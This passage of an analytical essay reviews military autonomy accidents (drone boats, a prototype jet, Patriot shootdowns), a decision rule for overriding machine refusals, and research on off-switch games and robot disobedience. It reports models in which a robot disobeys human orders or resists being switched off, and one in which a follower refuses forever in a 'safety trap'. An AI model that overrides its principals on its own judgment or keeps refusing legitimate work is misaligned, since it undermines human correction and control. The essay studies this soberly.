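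The point about integration events is fair, because an exercise is a much better place than a battle to learn that a boat doesn't respond to commands. The "tiny fraction" is harder to judge, because a total that mixes drones, interceptors and software doesn't show how often a group of boats goes wrong at sea. A software fix also doesn't address the sailors' complaint about what the company had told them.

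The boats' behaviour resembles a fail-safe. If the inputs were faulty, rejecting them may have been sensible. But the boats then idled, which is safe for one boat in empty water and much less safe for a dozen boats at night with other vessels moving between them. Because the boats ran the same software, they could also fail together, so a recovery plan that assumed one stopped boat at a time would have been of little use. Pentagon officials have voiced a similar fear about a language model stopping mid-operation.

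### The boat that started under tow

On 23 June 2025, support boats began towing several drone boats out of Channel Islands Harbor in California for a test. The drones were Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft (GARCs), 16-foot uncrewed boats from BlackSea Technologies. They were part of Replicator, a Pentagon programme that aimed to deliver thousands of drones by August. Their engines were in neutral, and their autonomy mode was off and was meant to stay off until they were well out to sea.

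In *Project Maven*, excerpted in Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled* (2026), Katrina Manson describes how one of the GARCs lurched forward at about 3:28 in the afternoon. The boat's autonomy mode had come on, which required it to keep 80 metres away from all other objects, but it was still tied to the towboat. It sped up, slowed down and swung from side to side in front of the towboat, which capsized and threw its captain into the water. The GARC then turned and drove back towards the towboat at speed, and nobody has explained why.

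The 80-metre rule makes sense on open water. But on a towline shorter than 80 metres, the boat could not satisfy it, because every attempt to pull away would drag the other vessel along. This probably explains the swerving, but not the return.

The captain had good reason to think the drone he was towing was inert. But an operator on the dock had just sent it a message by mistake, which disabled the safety lock that kept it out of autonomy mode. The captain could see the danger but had no way to control the drone, and the operator probably did not know what the message had done. The other crews had to rely on seamanship. Another captain put his vessel between the drone and the man in the water, and a third towboat pulled the man out about three minutes after the first lurch. He declined medical attention.

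DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat* reports that a Navy spokesperson said an "inadvertent command" had turned the engine on, but did not respond when asked whether a person or a malfunction had caused it. Manson blames a person. L3Harris, the defence contractor whose software was running the boat, said this person did not work for the company.

A slip of the finger does not fully explain the accident, because the mistaken message removed a lock but did not order the boat to move. Manson writes that the autonomy mode had "somehow" turned on. A person with direct knowledge told Reuters in August 2025 that the accident came from both human error and software failures, including poor communication between the boats' onboard systems and the external autonomy software. That account better explains how a locked boat started moving after one stray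 message.

The Navy stopped the activity for a safety stand-down and added safety procedures, and rival companies began to share safety lessons. Drone boats in the programme also got a physical button that blocks accidental commands, which should prevent the same mistake from having the same result. A prominent display now shows the current mode, which addresses the mode confusion in the harbour, where everyone believed the drone was in a mode it had already left. But neither the button nor the display would let a towboat captain stop a drone that is already under power, which is what this captain needed.

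### One boat stalls and another hits it

The Navy held a test off the California coast to show off the Pentagon's best drone boats. One boat stalled. Officials were still trying to fix the software problem when a second drone boat hit the stalled boat's starboard side, vaulted over the deck and crashed back into the water.

Reuters obtained videos of the collision. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) used the footage to identify the drifting boat as a Corsair, made by Saronic, and the other as a GARC, made by BlackSea. The GARC approached at high speed, hit a wave, rode up over the Corsair's foredeck and appeared to continue on its course.

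The people running the test knew that the Corsair had stopped and were trying to find out why, but the boat that was still moving was the more urgent danger. Their best option was to stop or divert everything nearby before looking for the cause, if their controls allowed it. One night in May, a dozen or more idle boats had created the same hazard, though nobody has reported a collision.

The Navy, Saronic and BlackSea all declined to comment to Reuters. The GARC may have failed to detect the Corsair, or detected it and failed to avoid it. An operator would need to know which, because a boat that cannot detect a stationary vessel needs different supervision from one that detects it but turns too late.

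The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that had acquired technology for the tests, then paused a contract worth close to $20 million with L3Harris, two people told Reuters. L3Harris said it stood behind the safety of its product. Reuters' source blamed both the June capsizing and the July collision on a mixture of human error and poor communication between systems. Anduril had said something similar about the boats in May, when it described systems built on different assumptions. Pausing one supplier's contract may not fix much, because all three events seem to involve the connections between products from several companies. When a connection fails, each company's software may report that its own part is working, leaving the operator with a stopped boat and no fault message.

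### Nobody watching: the VICAR 602

The drone boat that hit a rowing scull in Baltimore on 7 August 2024 was following its instructions. The VICAR 602, a 16-foot autonomous boat from Maritime Applied Physics (now BlackSea), was on the Patapsco River for a test that required its crew to disable the anti-collision system. It ran into a 27-foot scull from a local club. The rower jumped into the river moments before the impact. The scull was a total loss, according to Professional Mariner's *Autonomous vessel was in test mode when it struck rowing scull*.

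The people supervising the VICAR were on a separate vessel just north of the collision site. They knew that the software would not steer around anything, so they alone had to keep the boat clear of other traffic. The US Coast Guard, which closed its investigation in March 2026, found that only two people were supervising when there should have been three, and that both were distracted. They might have been able to stop the boat or warn the rower if they had seen the scull in time.

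With its anti-collision system on, the boat might have swerved and kept the rower out of the water, though the crew might have found the deviation annoying in the middle of a test. Disabling the system left the boat unable to deviate when it should have, and the crew who had to compensate were one person short.

This accident supports the attention model of automation surprise better than the Dutch survey could, because the survey covered only surprises that pilots had noticed. The VICAR's crew needed someone whose only task was to watch the river, and a rule that the test would not start without that person. More information about the VICAR's software would not have helped them, because they already understood what it would do.

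### An error just after take-off

On 6 April 2026, the YFQ-42A, a prototype uncrewed fighter jet, crashed near an airport in the California desert shortly after taking off on a routine test flight. General Atomics was developing it for the US Air Force, which wants uncrewed jets that can fly alongside its piloted fighters. Nobody was hurt, but the aircraft was destroyed.

General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) gives the cause as an autopilot miscalculation of the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. An autopilot can use these figures to work out how far to move the control surfaces. If it places the centre of gravity too far forward, for example, it may move them too far and raise the nose too sharply. This can happen while all the sensors are working, so a supervisor on the ground might see no fault until the aircraft moved the wrong way. At such a low height, the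 supervisor would then have only seconds to respond.

Taking control might not have been enough either. A remote pilot would have been in the same position as the captain of Qantas flight 72 if manual commands passed through the part of the software that used the wrong weight.

David Alexander, president of General Atomics' aircraft division, told Aviation Week that the fault was in a newly designed, high-performance autopilot (*General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*). The company changed the software, and flights resumed on 21 May after a safety review with the Air Force. The pause lasted six weeks, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash*. For a fault like this, fixing the software is a much better remedy than asking the operator to react faster.

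### The Patriot shootdowns

Two US Patriot missile batteries shot down friendly jets during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The operators had no obvious sign that anything was wrong, because the system appeared to be working as intended.

A Patriot battery uses radar to detect and identify targets, and a computerised control station manages its missile launches. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* notes that Raytheon, the manufacturer, has described the system as having "automated operations" with a human override. These operations are automated because an attacking missile may arrive within a minute or two of being detected.

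At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710*. A Patriot battery assigned to defend against missile attack there classified the Tornado as an *anti-radiation missile*, a weapon that homes in on radar signals. Such a missile would have been heading for the battery's radar, so the rules allowed the battery's crew to fire in self-defence. They fired and killed the two airmen aboard the Tornado, Kevin Main and David Williams.

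The operators had very little evidence that could have contradicted the computer. The Tornado's *identification friend or foe* (IFF) transponder, which is meant to answer a coded radio challenge, did not respond. FlightGlobal (2004) reported that it had probably lost power, although it seemed to the crew to be working normally. Important parts of the battery's communications equipment were still on their way to the Gulf, so it was operating in "autonomous mode". For a Patriot battery, this means working without its normal connection to other units, not firing without a human decision. The operators were also newly trained, according to FlightGlobal.

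A working transponder or a good link to headquarters might have shown that the approaching object was a friendly aircraft. Without the link, nobody corrected its classification as a missile. The missing transponder signal reinforced the error, because the crew would expect no signal from a real missile.

The operators could have held their fire. They had about a minute to decide, and the British inquiry thought the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft if they had waited, because its flight path was changing. But if it had been a missile, waiting could have killed them, and they had been trained to engage early and trust the system. In the terms used for the patrol boat, they showed deference to a machine that was wrong, and they launched a weapon as a result.

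The American and British inquiries emphasised different things. According to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US Central Command found no negligence. It concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and followed existing procedures. The British board agreed that misidentification was the immediate cause. According to a ministerial statement in Hansard (2004), other contributing factors included the failed transponder and the wide criteria for classifying an object as an anti-radiation missile. Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Panavia Tornado GR Mk 4A ZG710, Sunday 23 March 2003* lists the others: the rules of engagement, firing doctrine and crew training, the battery's isolation, its IFF procedures, the routing of aircraft, and the orders and instructions in force.

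These findings are compatible because the crew followed procedures that made them rely on a classification so broad that an allied jet returning home could fit it. Calling the crew blameless should not have reassured anybody, since another crew following the same procedures could have done the same thing.

On 2 April 2003, a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over southern Iraq and killed its pilot, Nathan White. The system had apparently mistaken his aircraft for a missile. According to The National Interest's *Fact*, White had detected the Patriot's missile and tried to dodge it. MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005) reported that a US jet fired on a Patriot radar in a separate incident.

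Commanders responded by banning fully automatic modes. They also told pilots to use the unencrypted form of IFF, which was more reliable, and the Army promised to fix the Patriots. The ban ensured that a person would make each decision to fire, but people had decided to fire on the Tornado, so the ban alone would not have saved it. Better IFF would have helped more, because it would have given those people a reason to doubt the computer.

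John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, worked on Patriot and similar systems for more than 35 years. His Armed Forces Journal article *Not by widgets alone* describes automation bias as an unwarranted reliance on automation, in which people stop monitoring properly and in effect hand control to the machine. Hawley said the laboratory team's assessment turned up no real surprises. The team avoided putting too much blame on the crews and traced their apparent mistakes to decisions that designers, software engineers, testers, trainers and commanders had made years earlier.

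He returned to the subject in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007), where he drew lessons from the Army's programme for designing equipment around its users, and in *Patriot Wars* (2017). The Center for a New American Security, which published *Patriot Wars*, attributes the shootdowns to a complex mix of human and machine failures.

"Automation bias" fits the organisation better than it fits the Tornado battery's crew. The term usually means following an automated cue instead of checking other available evidence, and these operators had hardly any other evidence to check. Friendly aircraft were flying constantly, and Iraq turned out to launch only a few ballistic missiles and no air attacks, so a crew with that history in mind might have doubted a sudden missile warning. But on the third day of the air campaign nobody could be sure what Iraq would do, and somebody needed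 to have taught the crew, before they sat down at the console, to consider false alarms.

*Machine Failing* (2024) also looks beyond the operators, attributing the Patriot shootdowns to how the military buys and develops software. It makes a similar argument about the destroyer *John McCain*, which collided with an oil tanker near the Strait of Malacca in 2017, killing ten sailors. The Navy initially blamed the crew, but later investigations found problems with the ship's navigation software. The Navy's own review criticised designers for adding automation without considering its effect on people who had trained on older equipment. Operators can still be at fault. The VICAR's crew were distracted, and no display would have changed that. But if investigators stop once they find a human mistake, the next operator may be left with the same screen and the same rules.

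### The departures that nobody reports

The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the US defence secretary, reviewed the Patriot's performance in Iraq after the shootdowns, which killed three people. It called the system's missile defence a "substantial success", SpaceNews reported. Firing quickly can stop a real missile, but it can also kill an allied pilot, so a commander cannot judge from the shootdowns alone how much the crews should have trusted the Patriot.

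The drone cases have a similar limitation. There are only a handful of them, and reporters learned about them because something went wrong. BlackSea had delivered more than 100 GARCs by August 2025, according to The Maritime Executive, but calculating an accident rate from two accidents in two months would also require knowing how many hours the boats spent at sea. The systems are also changing quickly. Manson writes that in mid-2025 Replicator's creators were not yet comfortable putting live ammunition on an uncrewed vessel. Barrett (2026), in *US Navy deploys GARC uncrewed surface vessel in first live-fire training exercise*, reported that in July 2026 the Navy confirmed that a GARC had taken part in its first live-fire training exercise. The boats may have become safer, or the Navy may have become more willing to accept the risk.

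The published cases include almost no departures that went well. If a patrol boat stops for a real net, the mission runs a few minutes late and the stop is logged. The operator may even override the boat, pass beside the net by luck, and remember the stop as a false alarm. Neither outcome makes the news, so the published cases cannot show how often a military system is right when it refuses an order, which is what an operator would most like to know. Routine reports like the one in which the four sailors recorded their warnings may contain some of the evidence, but someone would have to collect the reports from uneventful nights too.

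## When is overriding the machine the right choice?

Even if the logs from all those uneventful nights existed, and an operator knew exactly how often a patrol boat's refusals were right, the operator would still have to weigh the chance that the boat is right against the harm each possible mistake would do. If ignoring a correct refusal would sink the boat, deferring to it can be the right choice even when most of its refusals are mistaken. But the operator may need to override a boat that is usually right if a needless stop would lead to deaths.

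### A threshold for overriding

Let $p$ be the probability that a departure is warranted, given everything the operator knows at that moment. Let $A$ be the cost of wrongly overriding and $B$ the cost of wrongly deferring. An override is a mistake with probability $p$, so its expected cost (the average over many such cases) is $pA$. Deference is a mistake with probability $1-p$, so its expected cost is $(1-p)B$. Overriding is cheaper when

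$$pA < (1-p)B, \quad \text{which rearranges to} \quad p < \frac{B}{A+B}.$$

If wrongly overriding the machine and wrongly deferring to it are equally bad, the operator should defer when the probability that the machine is right is above one half. If wrongly overriding is much worse, that threshold drops towards zero, and the operator should defer even if the machine has only a small chance of being right.

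Doctors have the same rule for patients whose diagnosis is uncertain. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, explain that a doctor should treat once the probability of disease exceeds the harm of needless treatment divided by the sum of that harm and the benefit of needed treatment. Accepting the boat's stop is like prescribing a drug that may turn out to be unnecessary. In both settings, the harm of a wrong choice is the difference between its outcome and that of the right choice. $A$ is how much worse things turn out when the operator overrides a correct refusal than when the operator lets it stand.

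The rule also assumes that the probability and the costs are independent, and Djulbegovic and colleagues warn against counting the same outcome in both. An operator could make that mistake by counting only obstacles that would puncture the hull when estimating $p$, then lowering $A$ because some obstacles do no damage.

### The patrol boat in numbers

Say that obstacles block 2% of passages through the channel. The boat detects 95% of them, and it wrongly refuses on 5% of clear passages. Out of 1,000 passages, 20 are blocked and the boat stops for 19 of those. The other 980 are clear, but the boat stops on 49 of them anyway. Only 19 of its 68 stops are warranted. Bayes' rule, which turns error rates and a starting probability into the probability that a given alarm is true, yields the same answer:

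$$p = \frac{0.02 \times 0.95}{0.02 \times 0.95 + 0.98 \times 0.05} \approx 0.28$$

Whether the operator should override depends on what the boat is doing. On a routine patrol, a collision might be 20 times as bad as a needless delay. If the boat is carrying urgent medical supplies, the delay might be 20 times as bad as the collision.

| | Routine patrol | Urgent delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of wrongly overriding ($A$) | 20 | 1 |
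| Cost of wrongly deferring ($B$) | 1 | 20 |
| Threshold for $p$ | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Expected cost of overriding | 5.6 | 0.28 |
| Expected cost of deferring | 0.72 | 14.4 |
| Better choice | Defer | Override |

On the routine patrol the operator should defer, even though 72% of the boat's refusals are wrong. People already respond to fire alarms this way. Most are false, as Scientific American's *The paradoxical math of false alarms* points out, but leaving the building unnecessarily is much better than staying inside during a fire. Frequent false alarms also don't mean that the detector is poor. *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* (Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba, 1997) addresses the same problem in cars, where collisions are so rare that even a sensitive warning system gives mostly false alarms.

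In the urgent delivery, a collision adds a loss of only 1, for damage to the boat, because if something is blocking the channel, the supplies will be late whether the boat stops or hits it. But suppose a side channel would get the boat there with a few minutes' detour. Now a collision loses the supplies as well as damaging the boat, so $A$ rises to 21, while the loss from a needless detour is perhaps 1. The threshold falls from 0.95 to below 0.05, and the operator should accept the refusal and take the side channel. Before deciding to override, it is worth looking for a way to defer with little loss.

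The estimate rises from 2% to 28% because the refusal is itself evidence. An operator who ignored it would stay at 2%, below the threshold for a routine patrol, and would send the boat ahead. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) works through a similar mistake in a warehouse. A robot's sensors detect that a shelf bracket will give way if it grabs an item, but the operator on the floor cannot see the bracket and puts the chance of a hazard at 30%. A safe retrieval gains 430 on average and a hazardous one loses 840, so she should stop the robot only if that chance exceeds 430/1,270, or about 34%. At 30%, she would let the retrieval go ahead even if the robot asked for a review. Since asking carries a penalty and would change nothing, the robot does not ask, and the stack probably comes down. If she took a request for review as a sign of danger,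 she would stop the robot at once. Tong's robot always judges the hazard correctly, so a request can be conclusive in that model, whereas the patrol boat's refusal deserves some weight but much less.

### Hold and check

The operator can also hold the boat where it is and look for more evidence. A perfect check would prevent both mistakes, so its value is the expected loss from the best immediate choice, minus the loss from the delay. Before subtracting the loss from the delay, that value is 0.72 on the routine patrol and 0.28 on the urgent delivery.

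Suppose that wrongly accepting a refusal delays the boat by an hour, that the harm grows evenly over that hour, and that the time spent checking is lost whatever the check finds. On the routine patrol, a perfect check is worth making if it takes less than about 43 minutes. On the urgent delivery, the limit is about 50 seconds. The delivery's deadline makes a needless stop very harmful and leaves too little time to find out whether the stop is needless.

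Operators sometimes have no chance to check, as when an aircraft goes wrong just after take-off. Checking can also be dangerous, as it would have been for the Patriot crew if the Tornado had really been a missile.

In *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making*, Pauker and Kassirer (1980) derived two thresholds for a doctor who can order a test. The doctor withholds treatment below the lower threshold, treats without testing above the upper one, and tests in between. If a perfect check on the routine patrol carries a loss of 0.2, the operator should override immediately when $p$ is below 0.01, accept the stop when $p$ is above 0.80, and check in between.

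Real checks are imperfect, and some are worthless even when they are free. Suppose a nearby vessel's sonar detects 80% of obstacles and reports a false one on 10% of clear passages. If it finds nothing, $p$ falls from 0.28 to 0.08, still above 0.05, so the routine patrol should stay put. If it reports an obstacle, $p$ rises to 0.76, still below 0.95, so the urgent delivery should continue. Neither result would change what either operator does. If the sonar detected 95% of obstacles instead, a clear result would lower $p$ to 0.02 and the routine patrol could proceed. That check would be worth about 0.37, roughly half as much as a perfect one. It would still be useless to the urgent delivery, which would need a false-alarm rate below about 2% of clear passages.

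### What should change the estimate

These figures assume that the second sonar makes its mistakes independently of the first, but much of what an operator sees is not independent. A text alert, a chart symbol and an alarm tone may all come from one echo. An operator who counted the symbol as a second detection would raise $p$ from 0.28 to 0.88. Counting the tone as a third would raise it to 0.99, high enough to halt even the urgent delivery, although the correct figure would still be 0.28.

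*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) describes correlation neglect, the error of treating a machine's advice as independent of what one already knows when both rest partly on the same evidence. In the paper's mathematical model, this error can make people decide worse with an informative machine than without it. If the evidence overlaps enough, advice never helps, and either the person or the machine should decide alone. Independent evidence should therefore change an operator's estimate much more than another view of the same sonar data.

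The boat's record matters most when it comes from similar conditions. If echoes from steep banks raise its rate of wrongful refusals from 5% to 20%, $p$ drops to 0.09, but the operator on a routine patrol should still defer. The boat would have to refuse on about 39% of clear passages before overriding it made sense. At the original 5% rate, overriding would also make sense if obstacles blocked fewer than about one passage in 380. Frequent false alarms are therefore a weaker reason to override than they seem, at least when a collision is 20 times as bad as a delay.

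Signs of jamming are harder to interpret. If interference makes the boat stop on 60% of clear passages, a stop is weak evidence of a blockage, and $p$ falls to 0.03. That would justify an override on the routine patrol. But an enemy who jams a channel may also have mined it. If 5% of passages are blocked rather than 2%, $p$ returns to 0.08 and the operator should defer, even if a mine did no more damage than a net.

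### Should a machine let people stop it?

Designers can use similar arithmetic before a mission to decide whether a person or the machine should watch for trouble. Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, compare the two by combining each one's misses and false alarms with the losses from those mistakes and the prior probability of a failure. Suppose the patrol boat's operator, working from the camera alone, would notice 30% of obstacles and stop needlessly on 1% of clear passages. On routine patrols, the boat would do better, with an average loss per passage of 0.07, compared with 0.29 for the operator. On urgent deliveries, the operator would do better, with an average loss of 0.21, compared with 0.98 for the boat.

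That comparison assumes one of them decides alone. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a machine does better by letting a person stop it. A robot that aims to maximise value for the human is considering a single action. The human knows how much the action is worth, while the robot knows only the probabilities of its possible values. The robot can act immediately, switch itself off, which is worth zero, or propose the action and wait for the human to permit it or press the off switch.

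Suppose the action has a 60% chance of being worth 10 and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting immediately is worth 2 on average, while waiting is worth 6, because a human who never errs permits the good action and stops the bad one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with such a human, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot assigns some probability to both good and bad outcomes. The reasoning is the same as for the boat's operator, except that here the human's check is always right and waiting for it has no downside.

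The advantage of waiting shrinks if the human makes mistakes. If the human chooses wrongly 30% of the time, waiting is worth 3, which is still better than acting. At 40%, the two are equal. If the robot is 95% sure that the action is good, waiting is better only if the human errs less than 5% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a model in which people seldom err when much is at stake, but the same trade-off appears. They say, for example, that a self-driving car should not give an off switch to an unaccompanied toddler it is taking to preschool. They also warn that a machine will be hard to correct if it is overconfident and ineffective if it is underconfident.

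A follow-up paper, *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017), examines what is lost when a robot always obeys. In the paper's setup, the human sometimes gives bad orders. A robot can treat each order as evidence of what the human wants and then do whatever best serves that aim. If its model of the human is right, this robot does at least as well as one that simply obeys, and better unless the human is perfectly rational. The more error-prone the human, the more the robot eventually gains by disobeying.

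The gain can disappear when the robot's model is wrong. In simulations where the model left out things the human cared about, the robot disobeyed too often and could do worse than a blindly obedient one. Adding irrelevant factors to the model did less harm, because the robot became more obedient and still did better than the blindly obedient one. A patrol boat with no way to represent casualties on the far bank might likewise treat repeated orders to cross shallow water as blunders. Milli and colleagues suggest a trial period in which the robot obeys every order while checking whether its model can explain them. If the model often can't, the robot should keep obeying. They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but should err on the side of obedience for now.

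Both models are about uncertainty over what the human wants. On the patrol boat, everyone agrees that the boat should get through without hitting anything, but they disagree about what is in the water. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to this situation by giving the human and the machine different information. If one side's information makes the other's redundant, the better-informed side can decide alone. When each side knows something the other does not, requiring the machine to always wait can lead to worse outcomes.

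They illustrate this with an assistant that has code for deleting files. Only the human knows whether the computer runs the old or the new operating system, and only the assistant knows which system the code fits. Old code on the new system fails harmlessly, but new code on the old system crashes the computer. The average payoff is 1 if the assistant always waits for approval, and 1.75 if it runs old code immediately and waits only with new code. The boat and its operator also have different information: the boat has the sonar, and the operator may remember a mat of weed from the morning. The model would support leaving the decision to the operator if the boat could send everything its sensors had recorded and the operator could make sense of it in time, but few links and few operators could manage that mid-mission.

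The off-switch game also leaves out the operator's limited attention and most of their options. *The Oversight Game* (2025) presents a broader model that reduces to the off-switch game only if the human reviews every request and can do nothing except permit the action or shut the machine down. An operator watching several boats will miss some requests, and may prefer redirecting a boat to stopping it.

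### Refusing for ever

In *The Intelligent Disobedience Game*, Hornig and Mirsky model refusal as a game between a leader, the human who proposes each action, and a follower, the assistant that can refuse it. A refusal leaves everything as it was. The leader can recognise an action that reaches the goal but cannot tell which other actions are harmful, whereas the follower can tell all of them apart. The version for training software agents uses the following payoffs.

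| What happens | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|
| The follower obeys and they reach the goal | +1 | 0 |
| The follower obeys and the leader comes to harm | −1 | −1 |
| The follower blocks a harmful action | 0 | +1 |
| The follower blocks a safe action | 0 | −1 |

If a safe path to the goal exists, the leader's best strategy is to keep proposing steps along it, and the follower should block only harmful proposals. They then reach the goal in a finite number of steps. But the game can also contain a *safety trap*, a set of situations in which no action reaches the goal and every harmless action leads to another situation in the set. The follower can keep blocking harmful proposals there forever, earning a point each time, while the leader stays unharmed but never reaches the goal.

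A follower that is rewarded for each harmful action it blocks, but not for reaching the goal, does better in a trap than at the goal. Hornig and Mirsky see an advantage in not rewarding the follower for reaching the goal, because a safety system can then do its job without knowing anything about the mission. Penalising harm without rewarding refusals would at least remove the incentive to stay in the trap.

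A more serious problem is that the follower never misjudges harm. When it plays well, every refusal is warranted, so $p$ equals 1, which is above any possible threshold. The leader should therefore always defer, whatever the stakes. The game is useful for studying how a reliable guide should behave, but it doesn't help the patrol boat's operator, who has to judge whether the refusal is warranted.

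With its error rates, the boat is no longer guaranteed to reach a reachable goal. If the same bank produces the same false echo on every attempt, the boat will refuse a clear channel indefinitely. If the errors vary between attempts, an operator can get past a false alarm by repeating the order, but each repeat also gives the boat another chance to miss a real obstacle. A boat that misses an obstacle 5% of the time has a 40% chance of missing it at least once in ten attempts. Hornig and Mirsky acknowledge that real systems make mistakes, which makes traps more dangerous. They also acknowledge that their model assumes an unchanging environment, which a busy tidal channel is not.

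### What the arithmetic leaves out

Trials can only estimate a boat's error rates. If a boat stopped needlessly on 10 of 200 clear trial passages, its true rate of wrongful refusals could plausibly be anywhere from 2.5% to 9%, which would put $p$ between 0.18 and 0.44. This uncertainty doesn't affect the choice for the routine patrol or the urgent delivery, whose thresholds are far outside that range. It would matter if a collision were between about 1.3 and 4.6 times as bad as a delay, because the better choice would then depend on where in that range $p$ fell. The detection rate is harder to measure because obstacles are rare. Two hundred ordinary passages would include only about four, and a boat that missed half of all obstacles would still have a one in sixteen chance of detecting all four.

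The penalties to assign to errors and handovers are at least as uncertain. *Confidence-Gated Robot Autonomy* (2026) tests a robot that hands a decision over when its uncertainty passes a limit. When an error carried half the penalty of a handover, the best setting let the robot act on all its predictions. The best limit fell to 0.236, and the robot handed over often, when an error carried 20 times the penalty of a handover. Users of the method have to choose both penalties.

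An operator focused on the mission may overlook people who have no part in it. On the urgent delivery, a collision counted as a loss of only 1 because the obstacle was a net. If it might be a rower or a diver, which raises the average loss from a collision to 200, the threshold drops from 0.95 to 0.09 and the operator should defer. Deferring can also endanger outsiders, since a stopped boat is an obstacle to everyone else in the channel.

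The rule treats each departure separately, but an operator may face several at once, which makes checking harder. *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams* (2025) models this by letting the expected cost of human decisions vary with the person's task load. The departures may also share a cause, as they probably did when more than a dozen of the US Navy's boats idled in the same exercise. If ten patrol boats each stopped independently on 6.8% of passages, the chance of all ten stopping together would be about two in a trillion. A faulty update, jamming or a real barrier across the channel would be far more likely than coincidence, so the operator should not count ten stops as ten independent warnings.

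A shared cause can reverse the decision. Suppose the chance that the hazard is real is still 0.28, and a real hazard would affect all ten boats alike. Holding all of them on a routine patrol has an expected loss of 7.2. Sending one boat ahead has an expected loss of 5.6, and if it gets through, the other nine can follow. Overriding a single stopped boat was not worth the risk, but when eight or more are waiting behind the same suspected obstacle, it is worth risking one to find out whether the obstacle is real.

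## How do people react when a machine refuses or surprises them?

Operators rarely know the error rates needed to calculate a threshold, and few could do the calculation during a mission. They mostly rely on how much they trust the machine. Researchers have studied that trust by asking people to rate machines and by watching whether people follow them, and the two methods often give different results.

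### Judging a refusal from the outside

Gordon Briggs, who had worked on the robot at the edge of the table, later studied whether refusing an order makes people trust a robot more or less. In *Constructive Disobedience and Trust in Human-Agent Interaction*, Briggs and Wasylyshyn (2025) recruited volunteers from two US Navy warfare centers, 55 of whom passed the attention checks. The volunteers read about two warehouse robots that had each moved a pallet correctly. A worker then told each robot to put another pallet in front of an emergency exit. One robot replied "Okay" and blocked the exit. The other refused, explaining that doing so would violate safety regulations.

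The volunteers preferred the robot that refused. On a 7-point scale of how far they would rely on each robot, they gave it an average of 4.38, compared with 2.86 for the obedient one, which blocked an emergency exit. Two other trust questionnaires and a single question about trustworthiness showed the same preference, as did an earlier study by the same two researchers, *Trusting a Disobedient Robot* (2025). The volunteers were reluctant to rely on the obedient robot, but they were also lukewarm about the one that refused, since 4.38 is barely above the midpoint of the scale.

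The volunteers also rated the refusing robot as less predictable, by 0.76 points on an 11-point scale. Their answers varied so much that this difference could easily be due to chance, although the earlier study had found a similar one. They wanted a good way to monitor the robot's decisions just as much for the robot that correctly refused as for the other robot.

The refusing robot's biggest lead, more than four points out of 11, was on whether it "provides appropriate information". Only the refusing robot gave a reason for what it did, which makes the result harder to interpret. A robot that refused with only "Sorry, I cannot do that" might have scored much worse.

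The volunteers also knew that the refusal in the story was correct. The patrol boat's operator would not know whether a refusal was correct, and most of that boat's refusals are mistaken. Briggs and Wasylyshyn accept that needless refusals and missed hazards might cancel the advantage, and they were collecting data on both. Their volunteers judged a single written scenario. None of them gave the order, lost time because of the refusal, or had to decide what to do about it.

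People may react less warmly when a robot turns down their own request. In *When Robots Say No*, 38 people played a firefighting game with a robot teammate that declined to help them immediately. Their trust initially fell by about the same amount whether or not the robot explained why, but it recovered better after an explanation. The players were closer to the position of an operator whose boat has just stopped than the Navy volunteers were, because they needed help and didn't get it. The volunteers had read about the order, the hazard and the reason together, at their leisure.

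### An error or a choice

A machine can also lose people's trust by leading them into danger. In *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice*, Kox, Hennekens and colleagues (2025) tested whether it matters if the cause was a fault or a decision. Each of 44 students carried out two scouting missions in a video-game-like simulation, following a partner who could detect explosives. The partner was a virtual soldier for half the students and a four-legged robot for the rest. An experimenter in the next room controlled both.

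After a safe start, an explosive went off a few metres ahead. In one mission, the partner then explained that its sensor had been too weak to detect the explosive. In the other, it said it had advised the quickest route, despite the danger, because they were losing time. The students rated the partner's ability, benevolence (whether it acted in their interest) and integrity (whether it was honest and principled) after the safe start, after the explosion and after the explanation.

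| Average rating out of 5 | Mission with the error explanation | Mission with the choice explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | 4.0 → 2.4 → 3.0 | 4.2 → 2.4 → 2.8 |
| Benevolence | 3.8 → 3.1 → 3.8 | 4.0 → 3.2 → 2.7 |
| Integrity | 3.9 → 3.0 → 3.8 | 4.1 → 3.1 → 3.2 |

The error explanation raised the ratings of ability, benevolence and integrity, and almost fully restored the last two. After the choice explanation, only the ability rating recovered, and the benevolence rating fell further. The explanations had a large effect on how the three ratings changed (eta squared of 0.17, where 0.14 counts as large) and a larger one on how much the students liked the partner (0.35). Whether the partner was a soldier or a robot made no detectable difference, although both were only characters on a screen.

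The students had orders to inspect the area as thoroughly and quickly as possible, so the partner's choice was arguably within its instructions. They still marked it down for putting speed ahead of their safety.

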